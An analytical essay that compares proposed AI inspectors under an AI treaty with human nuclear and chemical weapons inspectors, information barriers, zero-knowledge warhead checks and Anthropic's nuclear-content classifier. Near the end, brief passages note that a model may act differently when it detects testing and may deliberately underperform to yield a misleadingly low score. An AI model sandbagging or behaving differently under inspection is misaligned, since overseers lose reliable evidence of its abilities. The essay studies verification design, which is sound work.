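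But an inspector with a fixed list of questions can't adapt, which was the reason for using an AI inspector instead of ordinary software. To guide the questioning during the inspection, the experts would have to see some of the system's replies, which the sealed environment is meant to keep from them. If they saw only a score after each round, they could still choose the next batch of questions, but they would miss the remark about the clotting test, and the inspector that saw it might not know that it mattered.

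## What dangerous knowledge do human weapons inspectors hold?

Most weapons inspectors hold very little dangerous knowledge. Routine nuclear inspectors check quantities of uranium and plutonium, which they can do without knowing how to build a bomb. When an inspection had to establish whether a country was working on a weapon, governments brought in a few specialists who do know how to build one, usually from countries that already have such weapons. Governments have not tried to reduce what these specialists know. They have relied on choosing them carefully and being able to punish them, and neither safeguard works well for an AI model.

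### Counting material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). Much of this is bookkeeping, for which inspectors need only scales, samples and arithmetic. They compare what a country declares with what they find. If a plant began the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, received 40 and shipped 30, it should hold 110, and the country would need to explain a measured stock of 104.

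Some treaties require even less knowledge. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left to confirm that none carried a banned missile.

*Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023) describes the limits of this kind of inspection. Kelley is an American nuclear weapons engineer who took part in the IAEA's inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya. In his view, staff who audit nuclear material "are not primed to detect nuclear weapon manufacturing". One of his examples is a Malaysian company that made metal parts for Libya's gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA missed the parts because no nuclear material was involved, and so did Malaysian customs officers, who saw ordinary aluminium or steel and hadn't been trained to recognize its purpose.

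This was a blind spot, and a restricted inspector could have a similar one for code that attacks a computer system.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognizes five countries as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Under Article I, these five may not in any way assist, encourage or induce any other country to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Under Article II, the other members may not make or acquire them, or seek or receive any help in making them.

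Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together restrict what an inspector may learn, although neither mentions inspectors. If an inspector from a country without nuclear weapons studied a working design, that country would have a citizen who knew it. The state that showed the design might have broken Article I, and the inspector's country might have broken Article II. The IAEA's statute also rules out spreading weapon designs. The agency's inspectors typically include nationals of more than 100 countries without nuclear weapons. Kelley concludes that inspectors with access to weapon information will have to come from the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty.

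This restriction helped to stop a plan for the IAEA to verify material that Russia and the United States gave up from their weapons programmes. The two countries and the agency worked on the plan from 1996 to 2002, and developed instruments that would give inspectors a decision without showing them the classified measurement. Kelley reports that the risk of leaking designs to inspectors from other countries still seemed too great, and the parties never put the plan into practice.

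Two nuclear powers that inspect each other have less to worry about because each already knows how to make a bomb, though they still guard the details of their own designs. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examined 99 verification arrangements in arms control agreements. In two-party agreements, states used their own inspectors in 58 of 61 arrangements, compared with 53% in agreements among many parties, where an international body did the rest. This pattern has several causes, including the difficulty of coordinating hundreds of mutual inspections, but it is also well suited to limiting the spread of dangerous knowledge.

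Chennery and colleagues also found that institutional bodies conducted 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, which follow a suspicion or accusation. These inspections seem especially likely to require a judgement about weapons, yet the organizations that conduct most of them have staff from many countries who cannot all hold weapons knowledge.

### Iraq: specialists with a list of addresses

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction. A new UN commission, UNSCOM, dealt with missiles and chemical and biological weapons. The Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq* puts the number of UNSCOM inspectors at 70 to 80.

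The IAEA created an Action Team to handle the nuclear part. According to Thorne (1992), a former member, the team started with only three senior professionals and two clerical staff below its leadership. The agency knew little about Iraq beyond what it had learned from its twice-yearly inspections.

On the Action Team's field missions, IAEA safeguards staff accounted for nuclear material, while specialists from the nuclear laboratories, armed forces and intelligence services of a few countries looked for the weapons programme. The American specialists had training in both weapon technology and intelligence analysis. The IAEA had no centrifuge experts of its own, so it brought them in, mostly from the United Kingdom, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States.

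Kelley, a former deputy leader of the team, thinks that without outside help it would almost certainly not have found Iraq's enrichment plants, and would probably not have found the tonnes of nuclear material Iraq had secretly accumulated. He may rate the contribution of specialists highly because he is a weapons specialist himself. But he also says that nobody at the agency's headquarters knew anything about the weapons programme, which is consistent with the small start Thorne describes.

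It is harder to say how much of the outsiders' success came from expertise, because they also had secret intelligence. At a briefing centre in Bahrain, intelligence officers told some American and British inspectors what to look for and where. The centrifuge inspectors searched for machines by serial number, which doesn't require knowing how a centrifuge works. Iraq is therefore good evidence that routine inspectors needed help, but not that every inspector needed to know how weapons work.

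Some of the most useful finds required no weapons knowledge. The safety department of Iraq's nuclear programme had provided firefighting equipment to every site, so its reports helped inspectors map the whole programme. During two raids on office buildings in September 1991, the team had to choose quickly among thousands of pages, and knowing Arabic was extremely important. One searcher identified two weapons programme progress reports that guided inspections for years.

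A restricted inspector with good topic recognition could plausibly do this kind of work and read the pages much faster. It might even find the firefighting reports more easily than a weapons specialist, who could tend to start with the technical files.

But a general scientific education was a poor substitute for relevant experience. In 2002 the team needed new inspectors, and German officials advertised for "physicists". Most applicants were young people trained in high-energy physics, with no experience of engineering or weapons programmes. Kelley argues for broad industrial experience instead. When there were rumours that a huge dam near Mosul was hiding nuclear construction, the team brought in an American dam specialist, who studied the site and found nothing suspicious.

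Specialists could not make up for missing records either. As of December 1998, the IAEA was still unsure how far Iraq had progressed in weapon design because it lacked the relevant documents, according to a statement of the agency's position reproduced by the Acronym Institute.

### South Africa: one person on the payroll

South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them in secret, and it invited the IAEA to check. The agency's existing staff could reconcile the uranium figures, which took hundreds of person-days. Investigating the weapons took about 30 person-days, but hardly anyone at the agency was qualified to do it. The agency happened to employ one vetted weapons engineer, Kelley, who did the work himself.

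South Africa had already destroyed most of the weapons and records, so the investigation relied on indirect evidence. As far as the IAEA could determine, South Africa's declarations about the weapons were true. But the government was very cooperative, and a restricted inspector would have a much harder job with a rival determined to hide something.

The agency then lost much of what it had learned from the inspection. Its files on day-to-day operations went missing in the late 1990s, and when some turned up in 2008, somebody shredded them. Every inspector who had gone to South Africa has since retired or died.

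### Libya: who may read the drawings?

*Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons* (Hart and Kile, 2005) records that on 19 December 2003 Libya publicly gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and agreed to let international inspectors verify this. Libya then revealed a set of drawings and instructions for building a nuclear weapon, which had come from Pakistan and which Western intelligence agencies had not known about.

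Most IAEA inspectors could not lawfully look at Libya's nuclear weapon drawings. The member states agreed to let two people see them, Kelley and a French weapons engineer, who both had clearance from their own governments. They had one day with the documents before handing them to the United States and the United Kingdom. Fox News' *Libya Gives U.N. Drawings of Nuclear Weapon* reports that the agency's spokesman said the drawings were under IAEA seal and secure. But the agency did not want to keep them, because it had no adequate security procedures to protect them. Even the American mission to the IAEA was not certified to hold such material.

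In their deliberately narrow public conclusion, the two engineers said that the drawings showed an arrangement of parts consistent with a type of nuclear weapon, and that the IAEA was in no position to model whether the device would work. Secrecy rules prevented them from saying whether the drawings were accurate. In effect, they did what a sealed AI inspector is supposed to do. They examined secret drawings using knowledge that most inspectors may not have, and they released a limited verdict.

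The inspectors also used the drawings to work out what equipment and materials Libya would have needed to build the device, and then looked for those in factories, universities and missile plants. This took about 30 person-days and covered around 20 sites. Like an inspector trying to draw out a hidden ability, they had to decide where to look next, and that took know-how. Inspectors without weapons knowledge could probably have visited the sites with a list of what to look for, but someone with that knowledge had to write the list.

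Inspectors whose expertise covered only nuclear weapons visited a biological weapons plant in Libya. They could tell that it was not a nuclear facility, but not what it was for. In 1999 and 2000, American nuclear specialists inspected an underground complex in North Korea and concluded that it was not a nuclear reactor, but they could not identify it either. A team with broader experience might have established what it was.

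Libya also shows that inspectors can recognize a danger that their agency's mandate does not require it to monitor. The engineers found furnaces in Libyan missile factories that could have been adapted for weapons work. The IAEA listed the factories for inspection, then took them off the list almost immediately because they did not process nuclear material.

### A field test with fake weapons

The best numbers on what inspectors can recognize come from Field Test 34, which the American government ran in 1967 (US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons*, 1969, now declassified). It was part of Project Cloud Gap, an effort to find out whether possible disarmament measures were technically feasible (Federation of American Scientists, *Project CLOUD GAP*). The government wanted to know whether foreign inspectors could watch the United States destroy nuclear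 weapons and be convinced that the weapons were real, without learning any secrets.

The test used 40 real weapons that were due for retirement and 32 fakes, split into four batches of 18. The inspectors were military officers with some training or experience in nuclear weapons, chemistry or both, and all but one were still on active duty. They received another ten days of training for the test. They had to call a weapon real unless they could give a reason for calling it fake.

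Each team had one of four levels of access. At the lowest, they could only look at the weapons from outside and measure them. At the second, they could also look through access doors and use a simple radiation counter. The third added more informative radiation detectors, and the highest added X-ray images. Classification experts counted the secrets that each level exposed over the whole exercise.

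| Access | Classified items exposed | Real weapons called real | Fakes called fake | All calls correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 34 | 85% | 3% | 48% |
| Second | 41 | 90% | 40% | 68% |
| Third | 60 | 92% | 53% | 75% |
| Highest | 112 | 95% | 62% | 80% |

Each batch had 10 real weapons and 8 fakes, so an inspector who called everything real would have been right 56% of the time. Trained officers did worse than that at the lowest level of access. At the highest level, they still missed more than a third of the fakes, although the test exposed over three times as many secrets as at the lowest.

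The rise with access is partly due to the test's design. The organizers built the fakes so that inspectors should be able to expose a quarter of them at the second level, half at the third and three quarters at the highest. One type was meant to fool everyone. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a real cheat would fare, but the results do show that inspectors can miss a fake even when the available evidence should expose it.

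The agency also checked whether greater expertise would help. Five teams of three people from the American nuclear weapons laboratories judged the same weapons on paper, using the information available at each of the four levels of access. They judged each weapon once from the test data alone and once using their prior knowledge as well. Across all four levels, they were right 66% of the time with the data alone and 68% with prior knowledge. Prior knowledge helped somewhat more with the fakes, raising the share they caught from 24% to 31%. Greater access helped far more, raising that share from 8% at the lowest level to 58% at the highest. When the experts received information equivalent to watching the complete disassembly, they judged every weapon correctly.

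This looks encouraging for a restricted inspector, since better access seems to matter more than deeper knowledge. But the laboratory experts could not set aside what they knew when they judged "from the data alone", so the first score probably already includes much of their expertise. The test suggests that extra expertise adds little for people who already know the basics. It included no inspectors without relevant training, so it doesn't show how someone who knew nothing about weapons would have done.

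The inspectors rarely detected tampering. After the weapons were dismantled, teams analysed samples of the uranium and plutonium in the host's laboratories. Laboratory staff rigged 187 of the 504 sample operations by secretly swapping materials or altering equipment, and the inspectors caught seven, or 4%. Most of those detections followed a malfunction or a mistake by the laboratory. A final team of three professional laboratory scientists caught none, though by then the staff had become better at cheating. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that inspectors would need complete control of the laboratory. An AI inspector would have the same problem, however much it knew, if the audited party ran the computers and chose which files the inspector saw.

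Simple accounting also went wrong when the inspectors tried to check that the weight of each batch matched the weight of the parts that came out of it. Unreliable scales, copying errors and mistakes in converting kilograms to pounds contributed to discrepancies of up to 800 pounds. That was only about 3% of the weight of an average batch, but about 93% of the weight of the nuclear material recovered from one. A restricted inspector should be good at avoiding such arithmetic errors, but it would still depend on scales provided by others.

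### Living with inspectors who know

Governments control inspectors who hold dangerous knowledge largely by choosing whom to appoint. Nationality matters most. The French and American engineers in Libya, for example, went home to countries that had possessed nuclear weapon designs for decades, and their governments had vetted them. The IAEA gives its own employees no formal security clearance, so it depends on member states to vet them.

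Inspected countries usually have some choice of inspectors too. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreements, a country can object to a proposed inspector, and the agency must then offer another. Iraq had no such control over inspectors' nationality after 1991 because it had lost a war. The IAEA's statute forbids staff to disclose confidential information, and national laws add heavier penalties, which in the United States can include a long prison sentence for disclosing nuclear weapon secrets.

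These controls often failed in Iraq. Some inspectors showed the Iraqis secret aerial photographs to speed things up, and others shared American maps they were supposed to keep to themselves. When Hussein Kamel, the former head of Iraq's weapons programme, defected in 1995, UNSCOM brought an interpreter to question him. Kamel told them to get the man out of the room, saying, "He works for me!" UNSCOM also let some missile inspectors plant sensing devices that had nothing to do with their task. Kelley says this damaged UNSCOM's reputation beyond repair, and the UN replaced it with a new commission.

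A leak can also happen through no fault of the inspectors. Iraq's full declaration of its nuclear programme contained sensitive details, so the UN released it only to the five nuclear-weapon states. A US Army team later published parts of a draft online without removing the sensitive material, including information on bomb design. The IAEA's Iraq office asked the United States to take it down, but it is unclear how many people had copied it by then. Such a mistake could do more damage when an inspector's records are more complete.

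Keeping expertise is another problem, since a shortage of qualified people can be as damaging as a leak. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the ban on chemical weapons, has about 100 inspectors, who normally serve for no more than seven years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame this limit for a brain drain. If every inspector stayed for the full term, about 14 would leave each year, and the OPCW would have to replace their experience.

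An inspectorate for AI would find this even harder. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. They note that chemical weapons have hardly changed since 1997, so the inspection rules from that year still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. An AI inspector would not leave for a better salary, but its knowledge would go out of date quickly. If its developers had removed part of that knowledge, each update could also reintroduce dangerous material.

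### Where the comparison with a model fails

A person's knowledge is hard to copy. Someone who wanted the French engineer's expertise would have to persuade or force him to explain it, which would take time and might not work. A thief who steals a model's weights gets all the knowledge in them at once, and can question as many copies as the available computers can run. Removing the model after the inspection offers no protection if the other side has kept a copy. The nationality rule, probably the most effective safeguard for human weapons specialists, therefore has no good equivalent for a model that both sides must be able to examine.

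Human inspectors can also be deterred, because they know beforehand that giving away secrets may end their careers or send them to prison. These threats would not deter a model. The parties can still punish the people who build, guard and run it, but those people may not know what the model will do. However, the parties can examine a model before they use it far more closely than they could examine a person. For example, they can run it thousands of times on the same case to see whether its answers change.

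Human inspectors cannot be made to forget what they see. In the 1967 test, the inspectors' notes, sketches and photographs captured an average of 56% of the classified items the inspectors were exposed to, including some they did not recognize as secret. One team collected a tiny sample of radioactive material from a work area that had supposedly been cleaned, and analysis of the sample revealed classified information. Foreign inspectors would have taken such information home in their memories or in traces of material on their shoes. The operators of an AI inspector could delete everything it had seen and keep only its verdict.

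Resetting a model after an inspection protects the audited party, but a model trained to understand weapon designs will still understand them. Human inspectorates protect both the audited party's secrets and the inspectors' own weapons knowledge by relying on the same few people. An AI inspector's developers would have to remove the knowledge that remains after a reset from its weights, or guard those weights as closely as the drawings from Libya.

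Resetting an AI inspector after each visit would also erase useful experience. In the 1967 test, one group of inspectors took an average of 26 minutes per weapon with their first batch and 16 minutes with their second, because they had become familiar with the shapes. The IAEA could send its own centrifuge experts to Libya because it had learned so much about centrifuges in Iraq. An AI inspector's operators could let it keep notes on methods, but the audited party would have to agree that the notes contained none of its secrets.

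## How have instruments recognized weapons without revealing their design?

Some instruments check a sealed object for a few agreed properties, or compare it with a trusted reference object, and show inspectors only whether it passed. Specialists have to decide what such an instrument measures, but the instrument contains hardly any information about how to make a weapon. This is encouraging for a restricted inspector, although these instruments detect things experts have already described, such as plutonium or a listed chemical. A dangerous ability in an AI system is much harder to describe that way.

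### How an information barrier works

Plutonium gives off gamma rays and neutrons that pass through a closed container. An ordinary IAEA instrument can use this radiation to measure how much plutonium is inside and which isotopes (variants of the element that differ in mass) are present. Those figures are secret for a warhead. An information barrier consists of equipment and procedures that let the instrument take the measurement but release only an agreed result, such as yes or no.

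The plan for the IAEA to verify plutonium from Russian and American weapons programmes, known as the Trilateral Initiative, produced a detailed design. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe how it works:

1. Staff put the sealed container in a shielded enclosure with a neutron counter and a gamma-ray detector, and start the measurement with a simple switch.
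2. Both detectors run at the same time, so that the computers hold secret data as briefly as possible.
3. Computers without hard drives analyse the readings. The program sits in memory that nobody can rewrite, and the data in memory that empties when the power goes off.
4. The system checks three conditions: the object contains plutonium, it has less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239, and the total mass exceeds an agreed minimum.
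5. A one-way link passes a yes or no to the display outside.
6. If anyone breaks into the system during a secret measurement, a separate "security watchdog" cuts the power, which erases the data.

The limit on plutonium-240 separates weapons-grade from reactor-grade plutonium. None of the conditions concerns a weapon's shape or how it works, so someone who took the device apart would learn two thresholds and some well-known physics, but not how to build a bomb.

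The host, which owns the plutonium, has to be sure that nothing secret leaks, and the inspectors have to be sure that a positive result is genuine. The design therefore includes an open mode, in which inspectors can measure unclassified material and see all the raw data. The switches that set the mode have no data connection to the measuring equipment, so the equipment works the same way in both modes. This would be harder to guarantee for an AI inspector, because a model's behaviour can depend on anything in its input, including signs that it is being tested.

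Inspectors would normally test an instrument on samples from the stock they are checking. Here those samples are secret, so inspectors have to use unclassified ones that may be quite unlike the real objects. Secrecy also made faults harder to diagnose. The engineers who built two American prototypes spent a lot of time looking for the causes of some faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the barrier hid the diagnostic information. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* reports that a former head of the IAEA's office for the project still counted authentication, or proving that the instrument is genuine and unaltered, among the project's unresolved problems.

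### Attributes and templates

The three conditions are attributes, meaning agreed properties that an object either has or lacks. In the other approach, the instrument takes a detailed fingerprint of the object and compares it with a template, the fingerprint of a reference object that both sides accept as genuine.

Attribute checks are easier to cheat than template comparisons. Glaser, Barak and Goldston note in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012) that once the parties have set the thresholds, the host knows which kinds of cheating will pass. If the minimum mass were half of what a warhead contains, for example, the host could remove almost half the plutonium and still pass. Comparing the warhead with a template would expose this, and could also distinguish one type of warhead from another. But someone has to establish that the reference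 object used to make the template is real, and its fingerprint is secret too.

Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the Trilateral Initiative, explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* why the project chose to verify attributes. The parties considered verifying that the objects were warheads or particular warhead parts, but this raised far greater security concerns and would have required templates that the IAEA could trust. They settled for confirming that a container held enough weapons-grade plutonium, so a positive result would not have shown that the plutonium came from a warhead.

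They also had to decide how many containers to check. They assumed, as a working figure, that diverting about 1% of the monitored stock could matter strategically. If 1% of the containers in a very large store were fake, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one fake (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

The working group found no technical obstacle to IAEA verification. Shea blames the project's end on the new governments in Washington and Moscow, while Kelley puts more weight on the fear of leaks. American engineers demonstrated their prototypes in 1999 and 2000, and another prototype followed in 2009.

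### Inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons

Norwegian scientists have built an information barrier with Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in a project that began in 2007, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars Norway from receiving help to make nuclear weapons.

Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative* (2010) describes a rehearsal in which the two countries swapped roles. Norway played a nuclear power called Torland that was dismantling a bomb, and British experts played the inspectors. The "bomb" contained cobalt-60, a radioactive material that stood in for plutonium. Each country had built a prototype instrument from the same design, and both worked in the exercise. The instruments showed a green light if a container held the declared material and a red light if it held none or too little, then deleted their data.

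Inspectors could ask the host to replace any module of the device and then examine the removed module. After a measurement, only the module that had processed the data would be off limits. This seems a good way to build trust in a machine that the host controls, and the parties to an AI agreement could do something similar with the computers that run their inspector.

By 2012 the device could measure real plutonium. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the team tested it on samples at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, improved the analysis, and tested it again on standard samples in 2014. The device checks only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeds an agreed threshold. The team also wrote two versions of the software, one in a high-level programming language and one in a low-level one, to find out which was easier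 to authenticate. The two governments say the work never involved discussing or using information that could help spread nuclear weapons.

This is good evidence that people without weapons knowledge can help build and check an instrument that recognizes weapons material. But the isotope ratio is only one property of a weapon, and the physics behind it is public. The two governments still call the device a research tool and expect it would be hard to use in a real inspection.

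A second exercise showed that a good instrument can do little by itself. In December 2010, Norwegians played the inspectors at a British Atomic Weapons Establishment site. The hosts would not show them plans of the building or explain how the containers were made. Without this information, the Norwegians couldn't judge whether the hosts could fool the radiation detector, and they never settled on a suitable way to use it. They left unsure how the operations they had discussed fitted into the dismantling process.

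### Comparing objects without measuring them

An information barrier still records the secret measurement, so someone might steal that measurement or tamper with the electronics. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a method that avoids recording it. Glaser and colleagues explain the method with marbles.

Suppose a host wants to prove that two bags contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. The inspector picks nine pairs and checks that their buckets match. The host then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair. If each bucket held R marbles and the bags held n₁ and n₂, the inspector counts R + n₁ in one bucket and R + n₂ in the other. The totals match only if n₁ = n₂, but they reveal almost nothing about either number because the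 inspector doesn't know R. A host who rigged one pair would go undetected only if the inspector left that pair unchecked, a chance of one in ten.

For a warhead, the host fires neutrons through the object and counts those that reach a set of detectors behind it. Before the inspection, the host secretly preloads each detector so that a genuine object will bring it to a known total:

preload + new count = (N_max − N_ref) + N_item

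Here N_ref is the count the reference object would produce in that detector, N_item is the count from the inspected object, and N_max is the count with no object in the way. If the two objects are identical, N_ref and N_item cancel and every detector ends up near N_max, so the inspector sees a flat image with some random noise. If the objects differ, some detectors show too many neutrons or too few.

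A dishonest host could preload the detectors to suit a fake, so the inspector decides at random which preloaded set to use with which object. If the host prepares one set to match the reference object and another to match a fake, the inspector will pair them as the host intended half the time. The chance of this happening five times in a row is 1/32, or about 3%. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

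In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested this idea only with calculations, which suggested that it could detect missing material without revealing anything else. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tried it on real objects, using two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium in place of a warhead. Neutrons left bubbles in the detectors, which therefore needed no electronics that someone could tamper with.

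When the inspected cubes matched the reference, the bubble counts varied around N_max, about 1,200, as chance would predict. Philippe and colleagues also tested four altered arrangements. Three differed clearly from the reference, but the result was less certain for the fourth, in which an aluminium cube replaced a steel one (p = 0.013). They recommend a stricter criterion or repeated tests for changes that small. They also note that the inspector is guaranteed to learn nothing only if the host follows the rules. A host who cheats risks revealing secret information, which may discourage cheating.

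*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* reports a later experiment that masks the object with a filter, so that inspectors can measure only the two together. But *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* concludes that decades of research have not yet produced a fully worked-out protocol that both recognizes warheads and keeps their design secret.

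An inspector using a template needs no knowledge of warheads, because the reference object supplies all the information required for the test. This method separates recognition from know-how more completely than any other, but it can show only that two objects are the same.

### A library of chemical signatures

OPCW inspectors visit chemical plants to check that they contain no undeclared chemicals from the treaty's lists. Their main instrument separates the substances in a sample and records a mass spectrum for each, a pattern that can identify the substance. Software then compares the spectra with a database of more than 5,000 chemicals.

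Forman and Gregg (2014), in *Chemical Analysis in Verification*, explain that inspectors can run the instrument in a restricted mode, in which the software searches only for chemicals in the treaty database and displays only those it finds. A company's secret ingredients therefore do not appear on the screen. The database holds chemical signatures, such as spectra, which can identify a banned chemical but do not show which ingredients and steps would produce it.

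The OPCW uses this mode to protect companies' secrets, not to keep weapons knowledge from its inspectors, many of whom are trained chemists. It acknowledges that the restriction can prevent inspectors from fully identifying what is in a sample. When inspectors investigate an alleged chemical attack, they do not limit the analysis to listed chemicals.

The concentration of a substance also affects how much inspectors have to know beforehand. Forman and Gregg say that at about one part per million, they can survey a sample without knowing what they are looking for. At one part per billion, a level more typical of blood or urine samples, they have to search for particular substances. Similarly, an inspector of AI records might notice a large folder of dangerous text because it looks unusual, but miss a few dangerous lines in ordinary files unless it knew what to look for.

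### Checking DNA orders against a hidden list

Companies that make DNA to order want to know whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous organism. Giving every company a readable list of dangerous sequences would make this easy to check but would also spread the list. SecureDNA, a free screening service run by a Swiss foundation, uses cryptography to hide the list from the companies and the orders from the service.

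The company's software cuts an order into short overlapping fragments. To check a fragment x, it computes a cryptographic hash H(x) and disguises it with a random number r. SecureDNA's servers then apply a secret key k:

H(x)ʳ → H(x)ʳᵏ → H(x)ᵏ

The first arrow shows the servers' step, and the second shows the company's software removing r. SecureDNA stores its dangerous fragments in the same form as the final value, so it can look for a match without seeing the order. The servers hold separate shares of the key, so none of them can do the calculation alone.

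Hashed answer keys for AI tests work in a similar way, but anyone with a copy of the key can try guesses in private. With SecureDNA, each guess requires the servers' help, so the servers can limit how many guesses a user makes. Because a match must still be exact, SecureDNA's developers also list altered versions of dangerous sequences that they predict would still work.

### The nuclear classifier

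The closest counterpart in AI is a classifier, announced in 2025, that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons.

NNSA staff spent a year in a secure environment trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Anthropic's Claude models. They then gave the company a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it with Anthropic's staff, so they could pass on what to look for without revealing the secrets behind it.

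Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and used example prompts from the NNSA to generate test prompts, some worrying and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts to both train and test the classifier.

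In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons-related prompts and flagged no harmless ones, with an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that most of the test prompts were worrying. If p is the share of worrying prompts, all the errors come from those the classifier missed:

1 − 0.962 = p × (1 − 0.948), so p ≈ 0.73

In a set of 300 prompts, only about 80 would then have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged almost 4% of harmless prompts would have a 5% chance of flagging none of those 80. In real use, harmless conversations vastly outnumber worrying ones, and even a 1% error rate would produce 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations. The test therefore measures how many threats the classifier catches better than it measures how often the classifier raises false alarms.

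Anthropic has since run the classifier on a share of real conversations and says it performed well. It caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who didn't know it was running. It also wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, which another tool cleared after reviewing several flagged conversations together. Anthropic did not publish error rates for real conversations, so the evidence of how well the classifier works in practice is mostly anecdotal.

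The classifier shows that an agency can share enough knowledge to build a useful detector without sharing its secrets. But Anthropic does not report removing nuclear knowledge from the model behind the classifier. That model may have used ordinary nuclear physics to interpret the indicators, and an inspector whose dangerous knowledge has been removed might lack that background.

### Moving the expertise

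Experts can build a tool that recognizes something dangerous without giving the tool the ability to produce it. For example, chemists recorded the spectra in the OPCW's database, and NNSA specialists wrote the indicators. The developers of a restricted inspector could likewise replace the general knowledge they removed with several narrow detectors.

The inspection would still depend on weapons experts, but they would do their work at an earlier stage. The inspector could recognize only the dangers that the experts had managed to describe. The developers would still have to decide how much a detector could safely reveal.

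### What a list misses

Screening against even a complete list of known dangers can miss altered versions of them. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI design tools to alter toxins and other dangerous proteins. The software that DNA companies use to screen orders did not reliably detect the altered versions.

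Wittmann and colleagues then worked with the makers of the screening software to fix the problem. The updated tools caught many more of the altered proteins that seemed likely to work, though still not all of them. The researchers relied on computer predictions and did not make the proteins, so it is uncertain how many would have been dangerous. People who understood both the proteins and the software had to find and repair this blind spot, because more searching with the same software would not have fixed it.

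The parties to an AI treaty would need to make such repairs quickly, and they might disagree about them. The OPCW updates its chemical database once a year. Outside experts validate each new entry, and the organization's Executive Council must approve it. The OPCW warns that the database may lack a chemical that a plant is making. New AI systems could make a list of dangerous methods out of date much sooner, especially if the audited system was good at inventing such methods.

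### Who vouches for the reference

Inspectors who use a template test must first establish that the reference warhead is what the host claims, because if it is a fake, the test will pass every identical fake. Experts on warhead inspection call this the initialization problem and consider it one of their hardest. Philippe and colleagues suggest that inspectors choose the reference from weapons in active service, presumably because a country would be reluctant to put fakes on its own missiles.

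Persbo and Bjorningstad argue that inspectors may be unable to prove that a weapon is genuine without opening it, which would reveal its design, so they have to accept some uncertainty.

The references for an AI inspector would be examples and labels written by people. Anthropic had good reason to trust the NNSA's indicators, because both wanted the classifier to work. A state would have more reason to doubt examples and labels written by a rival. With plutonium, each side can at least check the instrument's accuracy on its own samples.

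### Abilities have no fixed signature

Plutonium-239 gives off the same gamma rays whichever country made it, but nobody has found a comparable signature for an AI model's ability to help build a weapon. Two models could have the same ability and completely different weights. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* concludes that current techniques for studying models' inner workings are inadequate for reliably verifying the models to other parties.

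A template could still help with the narrower task of checking that a model has not changed since it was inspected. After a thorough inspection, the parties could store a hash of the model's weights and later compare it with a hash of the weights the host was running. But even harmless further training would change the hash, and a match would not help find abilities that the original inspection had missed.

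Inspectors can therefore check only attributes such as a test score. The UN board says that some recent chips can already support sealed tests that release only the score, though probably not securely against every state. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think that a data centre verified by both sides could support such private computations within a few years. That would give AI inspectors something close to an information barrier. But if the model deliberately underperformed, inspectors would still receive a misleadingly low score.

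Warhead inspections are easier to design because the host usually wants the inspector to confirm that a weapon is present. To cheat, it has to make a fake that passes for plutonium. Under a treaty that banned a dangerous AI ability, the host would want the inspector to find nothing, so it would only have to hide the ability. Nuclear inspectors face this harder task when they check a room for hidden material. In the 2009 exercise with Norway, the British team searched for both gamma rays and neutrons, because shielding against both is harder, and found the work very time-consuming. The OPCW's inspectors also look for something that should not be there, and at ordinary chemical plants the company's own staff take the samples.

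## Can the missing knowledge be lent for the length of an inspection?

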